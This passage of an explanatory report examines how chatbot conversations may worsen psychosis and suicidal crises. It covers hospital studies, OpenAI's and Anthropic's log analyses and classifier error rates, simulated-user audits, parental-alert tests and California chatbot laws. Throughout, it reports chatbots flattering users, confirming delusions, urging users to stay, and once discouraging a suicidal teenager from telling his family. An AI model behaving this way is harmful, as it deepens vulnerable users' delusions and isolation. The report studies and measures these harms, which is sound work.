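OpenAI also had warnings that it acted on slowly or not at all. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, many users of the app Replika had become attached to chatbot companions that ran on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Other employees argued that adults should be free to use such products. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working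 together. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2023, during unusually long conversations, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, threatened people and told a columnist that it loved him.

OpenAI ran the attachment study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveying more than 4,000 users and following 981 people in a month-long trial. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. The results came out in March 2025, the same month as the strange emails. The safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company let the idea lapse for months. Some people there thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. They had a point, because people who are already lonely or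 unwell may use ChatGPT more. But weak evidence can be enough to justify a precaution as small as a reminder to take a break.

The main rival explanation is that OpenAI was pursuing growth. It judged updates partly by whether people came back, and HH won on that measure despite the misgivings of OpenAI's own staff. People also return to a product because it is useful, so the measure isn't purely cynical. The strongest evidence of competitive pressure is from October 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. These events came too late to explain decisions made in April, but they show that the pressure continued after the company knew much more about the harm.

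Privacy alone therefore explains only part of the episode.

| | Evidence from 2025 | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Not seeing | Relatives, doctors and outside researchers had no access to the conversations, and many users had no complaint | A way for outsiders to learn of harm |
| Not looking | OpenAI held the logs but searched them for other things, and had no launch test for sycophancy | Searches and tests that already existed or were within reach |
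| Not acting | OpenAI released HH over its testers' doubts, kept GG for its other strengths and shelved the break reminder | A willingness to accept less use or a weaker product |

Privacy mattered most because it kept people outside OpenAI from seeing the harm. When a park becomes dangerous, parents, shopkeepers and the local paper will alert the police, even if the police would rather not know. Almost nobody outside OpenAI could do the same for ChatGPT, so the detection rate depended on how much the company chose to look. The exception was the users who mocked HH in public, and OpenAI responded to them within a weekend.

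It is less clear whether OpenAI's leaders underestimated the risk, because no record has come out of how large they thought it was in April. They may have had no estimate. Altman later attributed the problem to "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental-health professionals told the *Times* that this might understate it, because 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. The two figures don't conflict, because being prone to delusions is different from having one caused by a chatbot. Florida's attorney general has alleged, according to PBS, that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings. If a court agreed, the explanation that OpenAI didn't see the harm would be much weaker.

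OpenAI has since increased its monitoring of conversations. Its newer models can use summaries of safety-relevant context from a user's conversations, and OpenAI reports that safe responses in its tests improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. OpenAI says it also sends conversations in which a user plans to harm others to a small team of human reviewers. But the reach of human review is doubtful. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

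### Whether chatbots cause psychiatric crises

The nearly 50 crises happened during conversations with ChatGPT, but ChatGPT didn't necessarily cause them. It had 800 million weekly users by late 2025, and some of them would have become psychotic or suicidal that year in any case. A chatbot might set off psychosis in a healthy person or worsen an illness that has already begun. Late-night chatbot use might also just be a symptom of early mania.

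The best evidence from 2026 comes from medical records. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental-health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They looked for mentions of AI between December 2022 and April 2026, and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Chatbot use appeared to have worsened psychosis in 28 of these patients.

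The researchers then judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and had become the subject of the delusion in 6. It had apparently brought on symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3. Most of the 28 people had a psychiatric history, and 25 had taken psychiatric medication. So the records offer some evidence that chatbots worsen psychosis, but very little that they cause it in previously healthy people.

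For 17 of the 28, this was a first psychotic episode. The same was true of only 3 of the 17 psychotic patients whose chatbot use was harmless, such as looking up recipes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis may be especially vulnerable. But doctors may ask more questions about recent habits when a patient becomes psychotic for the first time, and so find more chatbot use.

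Doctors recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That period makes up about 57% of the study's timespan, so an even spread would have put 16 cases there. The extra 8 might be due to GPT-4o's sycophancy, but they might equally be due to a growing number of users or to doctors having read about "AI psychosis" in the news. The paper states that its design cannot establish causation.

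A Danish study has the same difficulty. Researchers searched one region's psychiatric records and found 38 patients for whom chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard told Healthcare in Europe that this was "the tip of the iceberg", since the records contain only what staff wrote down. He also thought part of the rise in cases came from greater awareness among staff. The same surveillance bias affected the hospitals' counts of blood clots. Recorded cases will probably keep rising for a while even if chatbots become safer.

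Individual case reports are more detailed, but the cases usually have several possible causes. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe a woman who was taking prescription stimulants and had slept badly when a chatbot encouraged her delusions. She recovered in hospital but relapsed three months later, after stopping her antipsychotic medication, restarting the stimulants and continuing to use chatbots intensively. Any of the three could have caused the relapse. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man whose illness they attribute to drugs, although a chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The 13-year-old in London had a fever and had not slept for a week.

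Some psychiatrists doubt that a chatbot alone can bring on psychosis. In Time, they describe familiar vulnerabilities in a new context and caution that people with no previous diagnosis may still have had hidden risk factors. They may be right, but their explanation is hard to refute because anyone can suppose an undetected vulnerability after the fact. It also matters less to an overseer, because the chatbot still did harm if a vulnerable person would have stayed well without it.

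The mechanism is plausible. People get tired of a conversation, change the subject, or tell a friend that he sounds unwell. But a chatbot can keep elaborating on a troubling idea indefinitely, as Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) point out in *Characterizing the spiral*. They mention a man with no previous mental illness who spent more than 300 hours in conversation with one. They present their account as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

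Dated chat logs could help test it. If delusional ideas appear in a user's messages before the chatbot encourages them, the chatbot did not start them, though it may have made them worse. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2026) announced plans with Stanford to compare the chat logs of patients with mental illness against their treatment records. Researchers could also use the dates when companies change their models. If GG caused many crises, psychiatric emergencies involving ChatGPT should have risen after late March 2025 and fallen after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August, with no similar change among people who used other chatbots. A single hospital's 28 cases in over three years are far too few to test this, but a national health system might have enough.

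Some decisions don't have to wait for the answer. We can conclude without a controlled trial that a chatbot shouldn't discourage a suicidal teenager from talking to his family.

### Users who say it helps

In the RAND survey, 91.7% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice found it somewhat or very helpful. RAND warns that this may reflect the chatbots' flattery more than the quality of the advice. The warning is fair, since HH's trial users liked it too. But the ratings shouldn't be dismissed altogether, because most of these young people were probably asking about ordinary worries, for which a patient reply and a sensible suggestion may be enough.

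Moore and colleagues cite better evidence from a randomised trial, in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a therapy chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list. The comparison is useful because many people would otherwise wait, but the trial doesn't show that ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not build as a therapist, has the same effect.

Some users also report benefits in the most serious cases. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026) notes that some suicidal users value chatbots for emotional connection, and that a small proportion of users credit an AI companion with preventing a suicide attempt. It cautions that feeling helped by a chatbot does not show that the chatbot is safe, and calls for studies that follow young users over time.

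Privacy hides these benefits too. Someone who decides against suicide after a conversation won't appear in hospital notes, and a reporter looking for crises won't find them. So anyone who knows about chatbots mainly from the 50 cases in the *Times* is also judging from a filtered sample and may overestimate the danger.

Even the company that runs a chatbot can find it hard to tell harmful dependence from helpful support. When GPT-5 replaced the warmer GPT-4o, some users complained that they had lost a friend. Some of them may have depended on GPT-4o's flattery, and the model may have been helping others through a bad year, but their complaints would have looked much the same.

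## Estimating harm inside private AI conversations

A company that can read its users' conversations may still be unable to tell which ones are harmful, and it has far too many to read. Researchers have tried to estimate the harm by collecting news reports, analyzing company logs with software, staging conversations with invented users, and testing whether a warning reaches a parent. Only the collections of news reports include people known to have been hurt, and the number is very small.

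### Cases that reach the news

Incident databases collect reports of harm involving AI, mostly from news articles. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched two of them, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. They looked for cases in which American users sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them.

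The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Many repeated the same story or described in general terms how chatbots respond to suicidal users. After the researchers removed these, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. When the researchers had an AI model estimate how many harms each entry represented, the total was 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries, one about harmful chatbot characters and the other about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The OpenAI entry added thousands of harms to the 2025 total because the company had published a statistic.

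A case gets into these databases only if somebody notices the harm, connects it to a chatbot and interests a journalist. Mengesha and colleagues point out that news-based databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. Someone who loses a job and a marriage to a delusion, then recovers, may never appear. The *New York Times* investigation covered only ChatGPT and found nearly 50 people who had been in crisis, though it used a broader definition of harm. The three cases for 2025 are best read as a minimum and as a guide to what to look for elsewhere.

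### From three cases to four million conversations

Mengesha and colleagues also estimated how many such conversations take place. They began with the number of Americans who use a chatbot each week, which they put at 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. Using OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT, they assumed that 0.15% of these people have a conversation each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They then applied the share of replies that fell short in OpenAI's tests, which was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

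| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with signs of suicidal intent | 4 million | 12 million |
| Of these, conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, bad replies rose by two thirds while the risk per conversation fell by nearly half. The main change was that more people were using chatbots, so a chart of bad replies alone would wrongly suggest that chatbots were becoming more dangerous. The researchers allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in their inputs. They gave a 59% probability that use had grown while the risk per conversation had fallen, and a 10% probability that the risk per conversation had risen. The remaining 32% covers changes too small to classify.

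The estimate of four million is probably too high. The failure rates come from conversations that OpenAI describes as challenging, and the company warns that error rates in its deliberately hard tests don't represent ordinary use. The trend is more reliable than the total if the tests exaggerate failure by about the same amount in both years. The calculation also counts users week by week, so one person in crisis throughout the year can contribute 52 conversations.

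### Signs of illness in ChatGPT's logs

The 0.15% figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which also reports that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Such signs appear in 0.01% of messages. Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT appear among 0.15% of users, but the groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added.

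ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, as Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week. OpenAI doesn't appear to have updated the percentage since, but its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts the number of users at more than one billion. If the percentage has stayed the same, user growth alone has raised the number of people showing these signs to at least 700,000 a week.

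These are people whose messages suggest illness, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it. People in distress may be especially likely to turn to a chatbot. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a survey in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought help with their mental health from it, including almost half of those in severe psychological distress. The logs also miss users who are becoming ill but write nothing that reveals it.

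Outsiders cannot verify the 0.07% figure. Raicu quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. OpenAI's announcement led with a 65% to 80% reduction in unsatisfactory responses. But the 0.07% figure does not reflect well on the company, since it implies that half a million users are in a possible mental-health emergency every week.

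### Why the two counts cannot be divided

In a detection rate, the reported cases must be a subset of the total they are divided by. Dividing the three reported cases by the 560,000 users showing signs therefore gives a meaningless estimate of how often harm comes to light, about one case in 187,000.

The three cases are of self-harm or suicide among Americans over a year, while the 560,000 are people worldwide who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in one week. Someone whose suicide reached the newspapers may never have shown signs of psychosis, and most of the 560,000 may have come to no harm from ChatGPT.

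Using the four million bad replies instead would correct the country and the year but not the main problem. A bad reply is a risk, and presumably most people who receive one don't go on to hurt themselves. To calculate a detection rate, researchers would have to start with people known to have been harmed, such as hospital patients, and find out how many of them a journalist or the company had learned about.

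### Most flags are wrong

Software that searches for a rare condition makes two kinds of mistake. Its *sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of people without the condition that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose OpenAI's 0.07% is exactly right, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. Among a million users, it would produce these results:

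| | Show signs | Show no signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 665 | 9,993 | 10,658 |

The classifier flags about 1.07% of users, 15 times the true share, and only about 6% of its flags are right. Healthy users are so numerous that 1% of them greatly outnumber all the ill ones, so the many false flags don't mean the classifier is bad. OpenAI compares this to testing for rare diseases and says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

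Even when most of the flags are wrong, they can still give the right total if the error rates are known. The share flagged is made up of correct and false flags:

share flagged = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives

true share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, the true share is (0.010658 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.000658 ÷ 0.94 = 0.07%. The calculation does not identify which individual flags are right.

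In practice, nobody knows the specificity exactly, and a tiny error in it makes the estimate badly wrong. The next table holds the flagged share at 1.07% and sensitivity at 95% but varies the specificity the analyst assumes.

| Specificity the analyst assumes | Estimated share of users with signs |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.04% |
| 99.0% (correct) | 0.07% |
| 99.1% | 0.18% |
| 99.2% | 0.28% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity either makes the estimate two and a half times too high or produces a negative number of ill people. A similar error in sensitivity hardly matters. Even assuming a sensitivity of 85% would only raise the estimate to 0.08%.

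Checking the classifier against 10,000 users known to be well would not be enough. It should wrongly flag about 100 of them, but chance could easily make that 80 or 120, which covers the whole range in the table and more. To estimate the false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points, the analyst would need about four million such users.

Having clinicians read a random sample of the flagged conversations takes much less work. If they read 1,000, they should find about 62 correct flags, and sampling error would put the resulting estimate between roughly 0.05% and 0.09%. Researchers would still need to know the classifier's sensitivity, the share of real cases it flags. In the example, it misses 35 people among 989,342 unflagged users, or about one in 28,000, so reading unflagged conversations at random would turn up almost none of them. Researchers would do better to run the classifier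 on the chats of patients who have already been diagnosed.

OpenAI's announcement gives neither error rate and doesn't make clear whether the 0.07% is the share flagged or a corrected estimate. If it is the share flagged, the specificity must be at least about 99.93%, because otherwise false flags alone would exceed 0.07%. Even a classifier that accurate could produce a badly wrong figure. With a specificity of 99.95%, about five in seven of the flags would be false, and the true share would be 0.02%. The 0.07% could also be too low if the classifier misses many cases. OpenAI calls it an initial estimate that may change materially.

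### What Anthropic found in Claude's conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has searched its logs for something broader than illness. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025 to study what it calls disempowerment. A conversation is disempowering if it leaves someone with less accurate beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values.

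The researchers used Clio, a tool for studying conversations without reading them. A small AI model first discarded conversations where disempowerment was irrelevant, such as most requests for help with code. A larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" and described what happened in them. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and the researchers saw only summaries of the groups.

Anthropic reports that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion. About 1 in 2,100 had severe potential to distort value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. These figures measure potential harm because a transcript rarely shows what the user believed or did afterwards. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, around 8% had at least moderate potential for one of these distortions.

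The researchers compared the larger model's ratings with human ones, and over 95% fell within one level. On a four-level scale, that is a loose standard for measuring something rare. About 1 in 245 conversations got a "moderate" rating for reality distortion. If the model wrongly rated one in ten moderate conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for around half of the 1 in 1,300 conversations rated severe, and all of them would still count as within one level. Mistakes in the other direction would hide severe cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

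They also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, users had typically sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not go back and tell it.

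Users' ratings would be a poor way to find these cases. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. People who had acted against their own values tended to give low ratings, but those who had adopted false beliefs rated their conversations favourably. A company that waits for complaints will therefore miss many of the delusions, though it will hear about text messages that users regret sending.

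Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers had to measure this trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. One possible reason is that Claude improved in other ways, so users had fewer mistakes to report. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 300 are complaints that Claude got something wrong. If those complaints disappear, the disempowering share rises from 5% to about 7%, although the number is still 50. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or the risk may really have grown. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

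The December study counted conversations, so someone who opened many chats could appear in it many times. In a later study of the guidance people seek from Claude, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. More than a third of the sampled conversations therefore came from people already in the sample. Counting each person once prevents heavy users from dominating the results, but it also discards most of what these users, who may be the ones in trouble, wrote.

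### Software that checks only the replies

To avoid judging users at all, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft built detectors for eight kinds of chatbot behaviour in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, such as claiming to be conscious, asking the user to stay because the chatbot needs company, and presenting itself as better than human friends. None of these behaviours proves that anyone has come to harm, but the detectors need only the chatbot's replies, and the company can change how its chatbot replies.

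The best detector uses a classifier that needs little compute to pick out suspicious replies, then a large AI model that must confirm each one. On a human-labelled test set, 86% of its flags were right and it found 76% of the behaviours. The 86% would be lower in ordinary traffic, where the behaviours are rare, because the researchers deliberately filled the test set with examples of them.

The team's four detectors flagged between 0.4% and 3.8% of replies in a sample of ordinary conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a nearly tenfold difference. The two-stage detector flagged 1.5% and the large model alone flagged only 0.4%, which is odd because the two-stage detector flags a reply only if the large model also flags it. Akpinar and colleagues say that results like these generally can't establish how common the behaviours are.

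The detectors may be more useful for finding patterns within a conversation. In chats from people who had experienced delusions, when a chatbot reply showed one of the behaviours, the next reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to show it too. A run of 40 affectionate sentences from a chatbot is worth investigating, although a single one means little. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* also acknowledges that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or across several conversations.

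### Conversations with an invented user

Outsiders who can't see the logs can simulate users. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a person drifting into delusion or conspiracy theories. The conversations started from 14 opening messages on subjects such as vaccines, UFOs and the user's special importance, and each ran for 20 turns. Research assistants graded every chatbot reply for four good behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four bad ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

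The team tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, each in two ways, in 56 conversations. In half of them, research assistants entered the invented user's messages into ChatGPT by hand, as a real user would. In the other half, software sent the messages through the API, the connection that programmers use. Most researchers test models through the API because it is fast and cheap, and OpenAI offered versions there that were supposed to match ChatGPT.

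The API and ChatGPT results didn't match. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as it did in ChatGPT, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in ChatGPT than through the API. A researcher who used only the API would therefore have overestimated how much safer ChatGPT became when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 still showed only about a third as much bad behaviour as GPT-4o, but it flattered the user nearly once per reply.

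In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often, but at different times. GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. An average over the whole conversation would hide this difference, which could matter a great deal to someone who gets worse during the conversation.

Audit results can also go out of date quickly. The team based its audit on SpiralBench, an automated test of the same behaviours. In a SpiralBench test of GPT-5 through the API in August 2025, bad behaviour was about ten times as common as good. By October, with the same prompts and supposedly the same model, good behaviour was more common than bad by a similar margin.

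An audit shows what a chatbot does in a given situation but not how often real people get into that situation. Twenty turns are very few compared with the thousands of messages in some known cases, and the team switched off the memory that ChatGPT normally carries between chats. The two human graders agreed only moderately. The invented user was also not always convincing. In one conversation it kept sending messages as it said it had called a crisis line, was riding in an ambulance and had reached the hospital, and GPT-5 responded as if nothing were strange.

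Still, unlike someone searching the logs, an auditor doesn't have to guess how many cases the test missed, because the auditor wrote the user's part and knows what is wrong with the user.

### Alerts that did not arrive

The same advantage lets testers check whether a warning reaches a parent. Since September 2025, parents who link their account to a teenager's ChatGPT account can receive an alert if OpenAI's systems detect a serious risk. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, describes its test of these alerts in *ChatGPT for Teens*. It tested ChatGPT before and after 18 August 2026, when OpenAI launched a version for teenagers and extended the alerts, which already covered suicide, self-harm and violence, to eating disorders.

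After the launch, the testers created more than a dozen accounts, registered them to teenagers and linked each to a parent. They played four characters, including a 14-year-old who asks for a plan to end her life and a 16-year-old who hides her purging from her family. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All included explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

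The testers did receive four alerts on two accounts that they had used for weeks.

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists judged to need a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts received | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days | within the hour |

Two alerts for 541 worrying prompts can be enough, because a parent needs only one if it comes in time. The account tested after the launch did well on that measure, though its alerts didn't show when the conversation had taken place. The account tested before the launch did badly, since a parent could have learned of a crisis three days late.

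Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a disclosure is. If so, a teenager who first mentions suicide after a year of using ChatGPT for homework might be no better protected than the new accounts were.

OpenAI offered a different explanation when it reviewed a draft. It said that a parent's and teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent, and it then added this to its help pages. The testers found that some of their new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and they stood by their interpretation.

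How much can be inferred from the lack of alerts depends on how many accounts had been linked for long enough, which isn't stated in the reply. Suppose there were 13 new accounts and all of them qualified. If each had a 20% chance of triggering an alert, the chance of seeing no alerts would be only about 5%, so the true chance per account is probably below 20%. If only five accounts qualified, the chance of seeing no alerts would be about 5% even if each had a 45% chance of triggering one. Either rate would worry a parent who relies on the alerts, but a lack of alerts from five accounts is much weaker evidence that new accounts get none.

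The new accounts were also on ChatGPT's free tier, while the two that produced alerts were paid accounts that had received hundreds of prompts. Any of these differences could have affected whether an alert was sent. The shorter delay can't confidently be attributed to the new version, because the testers used one long-running account before the launch and another after it, and OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model in between.

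If OpenAI alerted parents to every flag from a classifier like the one in the earlier example, it would wrongly alarm about 15 families for each one it rightly warned. But explicit requests for a suicide plan should be much easier to tell apart from ordinary conversation than possible signs of mania are. Common Sense Media found that some AI mental-health apps made for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. Fast alerts are therefore possible, but they may be harder at ChatGPT's size, since those apps have far fewer users, who expect to discuss mental health.

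### Combining the measurements

Each method supplies a different part of the same calculation:

harms = conversations × share with a user at risk × share of those with a bad reply × share of bad replies that lead to harm

Company logs can supply the number of conversations and, with the errors described above, the share with a user at risk. Audits can help estimate how often the chatbot replies badly. Multiplying these three factors gave the estimate of four million bad replies. Nobody has a good figure for how often a bad reply leads to harm, and neither logs nor audits can provide one, because the harm happens after the conversation. Researchers would have to follow users over time, through surveys or medical records, and compare them with similar people who received better replies.

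Audits could also measure how much a company's own classifiers miss. Outside testers could hold several hundred staged conversations and afterwards tell the company which accounts were theirs. The company would report how many of those conversations its classifier had flagged. Staged conversations may be easier or harder to flag than real ones, so it would help to repeat the test with chats that former patients have agreed to share.

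Comparing two overlapping lists of real cases could provide an estimate of the detection rate, which incident counts alone can't. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose that, in one region and year, hospitals identify 60 patients whose psychosis a chatbot made worse, and the chatbot's maker identifies 200 such users. If 15 people are on both lists, the company found 25% of the hospitals' cases. If it found the same share of all cases, there were 200 ÷ 0.25 = 800 in total, and the hospitals detected 60 of them, or 7.5%.

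The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. The most severe cases are probably more likely to be on both, which would make the true total higher than 800. The two news-based incident databases would be a poor pair, since they draw on much the same articles. Someone would also have to match patients with their chats, which raises questions about who should have that access.

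If companies and hospitals start looking for harm more carefully, their counts will go up, through the same surveillance bias that made careful hospitals look dangerous. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI wasn't searching conversations for distress in early 2025, so almost anything it found later would have looked like an increase. Suppose a new classifier finds 80% of cases where the old one found 50%, while the share of users in trouble falls from 0.10% to 0.07%. Among a million users, the number of cases found rises from 500 to 560, even though the number of people in trouble falls from 1,000 to 700.

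The count can also rise because people use chatbots more. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time. If software wrongly flags one message in 200,000, someone who sends 50 messages a week has a 0.025% chance of a false flag, and someone who sends 100 has a 0.05% chance. The share of users flagged each week would rise even if nobody's health had changed.

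A company can check for both problems by running its old and new classifiers on the same conversations and reporting results per message as well as per user. OpenAI has warned that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones, so running both classifiers is all the more important. Parents won't be able to make these checks. If OpenAI makes its alerts more sensitive, more parents will hear that their child has talked about suicide, and people outside the company will struggle to tell whether more teenagers are in danger or OpenAI is alerting parents to a larger share of cases.

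## Who should be able to look, and at what cost to privacy

OpenAI could find out whether a rise in alerts came from more danger or from better detection, because it has both the conversations and the software that searches them. Nobody outside the company has either. The argument for outside access is that if a provider alone holds the logs, chooses what to publish about them, and gains from good news, then the best figures on harm come from the party that high figures would embarrass most, and nobody else can correct them.

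### Does the argument hold?

Researchers outside the provider can see some of the logs because users can copy their own conversations. Moore and colleagues, for example, studied the chats of 19 people. But people who hand over their chats usually know already that something has gone wrong. Only the provider has everyone else's chats, and nobody can tell how common a harm is without them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar point for the Knight First Amendment Institute while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. They argued that researchers can see some of the harm on social media because much of the content is public, but can't do the same with generative AI.

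Providers have also mostly decided for themselves what to publish. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis and Anthropic's study of disempowerment were both voluntary, and either company could stop publishing such work or change its method.

Companies may gain even more from having no news about a harm than from having good news. OpenAI's published figure on suicidal thinking inflated one count of incidents for 2025, while a competitor that had never measured the problem would have added nothing to the count. Measuring a harm can also create legal duties, which gives a company another reason not to look.

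California's first statute on companion chatbots, SB 243, gave extra protection to users the company *knew* were minors, so a company that didn't ask had fewer duties. A second statute, Adam's Law, replaces that rule and requires a company either to determine each user's age or to treat everyone as a child (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to resist publishing statistics on harm. Hiring experts to judge medical or legal answers is expensive, poor results could lead to lawsuits, and data on how people use a chatbot might help competitors. They replied that companies already leave other people to bear the costs of AI, that the reports are meant to expose poor performance, and that a concentrated market would benefit from more competition. These replies are reasonable, but their essay doesn't discuss a harder objection, which is that users may not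 want anyone to search their conversations.

There is a good case for having someone outside the company check its figures. That case supports letting outsiders read conversations freely less strongly, because checking a figure may require very little reading.

### What an outsider could check

| Arrangement | What it lets an outsider check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary transparency reports | The company's published rates and stated methods | Whether the rates are right |
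| SB 243 reports, from July 2027 | The number of referrals to crisis services | Suicidal users the software missed |
| Adam's Law audits, from 2029 at the latest for existing chatbots | Whether the company follows its policies and the law | How common harm is |
| Regulators' demands | Internal documents | Anything the company never recorded |
| Assessors inside the company | Systems and records within an agreed scope | Everything outside that scope |
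| Research partnerships | Data the company agrees to share | Topics the company would rather avoid |
| Donated logs | Whole conversations, with the user's own account | Users who don't donate |

Narayanan and Kapoor want transparency reports to define each kind of harm, explain how the company detects it, and state how often it occurred and how well the safeguards worked. They argue that analysing a small sample would be enough. A small sample is enough for common problems, such as wrong answers about divorce law. But if about 1 conversation in 1,300 has severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, as Anthropic estimated, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 8 such conversations, give or take 3. A report on rare harms needs either a much larger sample or software to pick out likely cases, and readers would have to trust that software.

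California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), has required chatbot companies to make crisis referrals since January 2026. From 1 July 2027, they must also report each year the number of referrals they issued and their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The reports may not include any personal information, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will post the data online.

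A count of referrals is easy to misread. Suppose two chatbots each have 1,000 conversations in which a user mentions suicide. One refers the user to a crisis line in 900 of them and the other in 300. The company with the worse chatbot will report a third as many referrals, and a reader may conclude that fewer of its users are in trouble. The company also doesn't have to include its number of users in the report.

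The final law omits three requirements from an earlier draft that would have provided more information. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the draft required companies to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts, count how often the chatbot itself raised the subject, and submit to regular outside audits. The second count would have measured the product's behaviour directly.

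Other states have mostly focused on what users see. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counts twelve companion-chatbot laws, in eleven states, that require crisis referrals and disclosure that the user is talking to an AI. New York's companion law, as enacted in 2025, requires both but does not require a yearly report.

Adam's Law, which California's governor signed on 10 September 2026, brings the audits back for chatbots that children may use (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). Most of its duties begin in July 2027. Companies must have a first child safety audit by January 2029, or before launch if the chatbot is released after that, and another every two years. The auditor gets whatever documentation the audit reasonably requires and certifies the results under penalty of perjury. The public gets a high-level summary. California's attorney general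 gets a fuller one and can demand the report itself only for cause.

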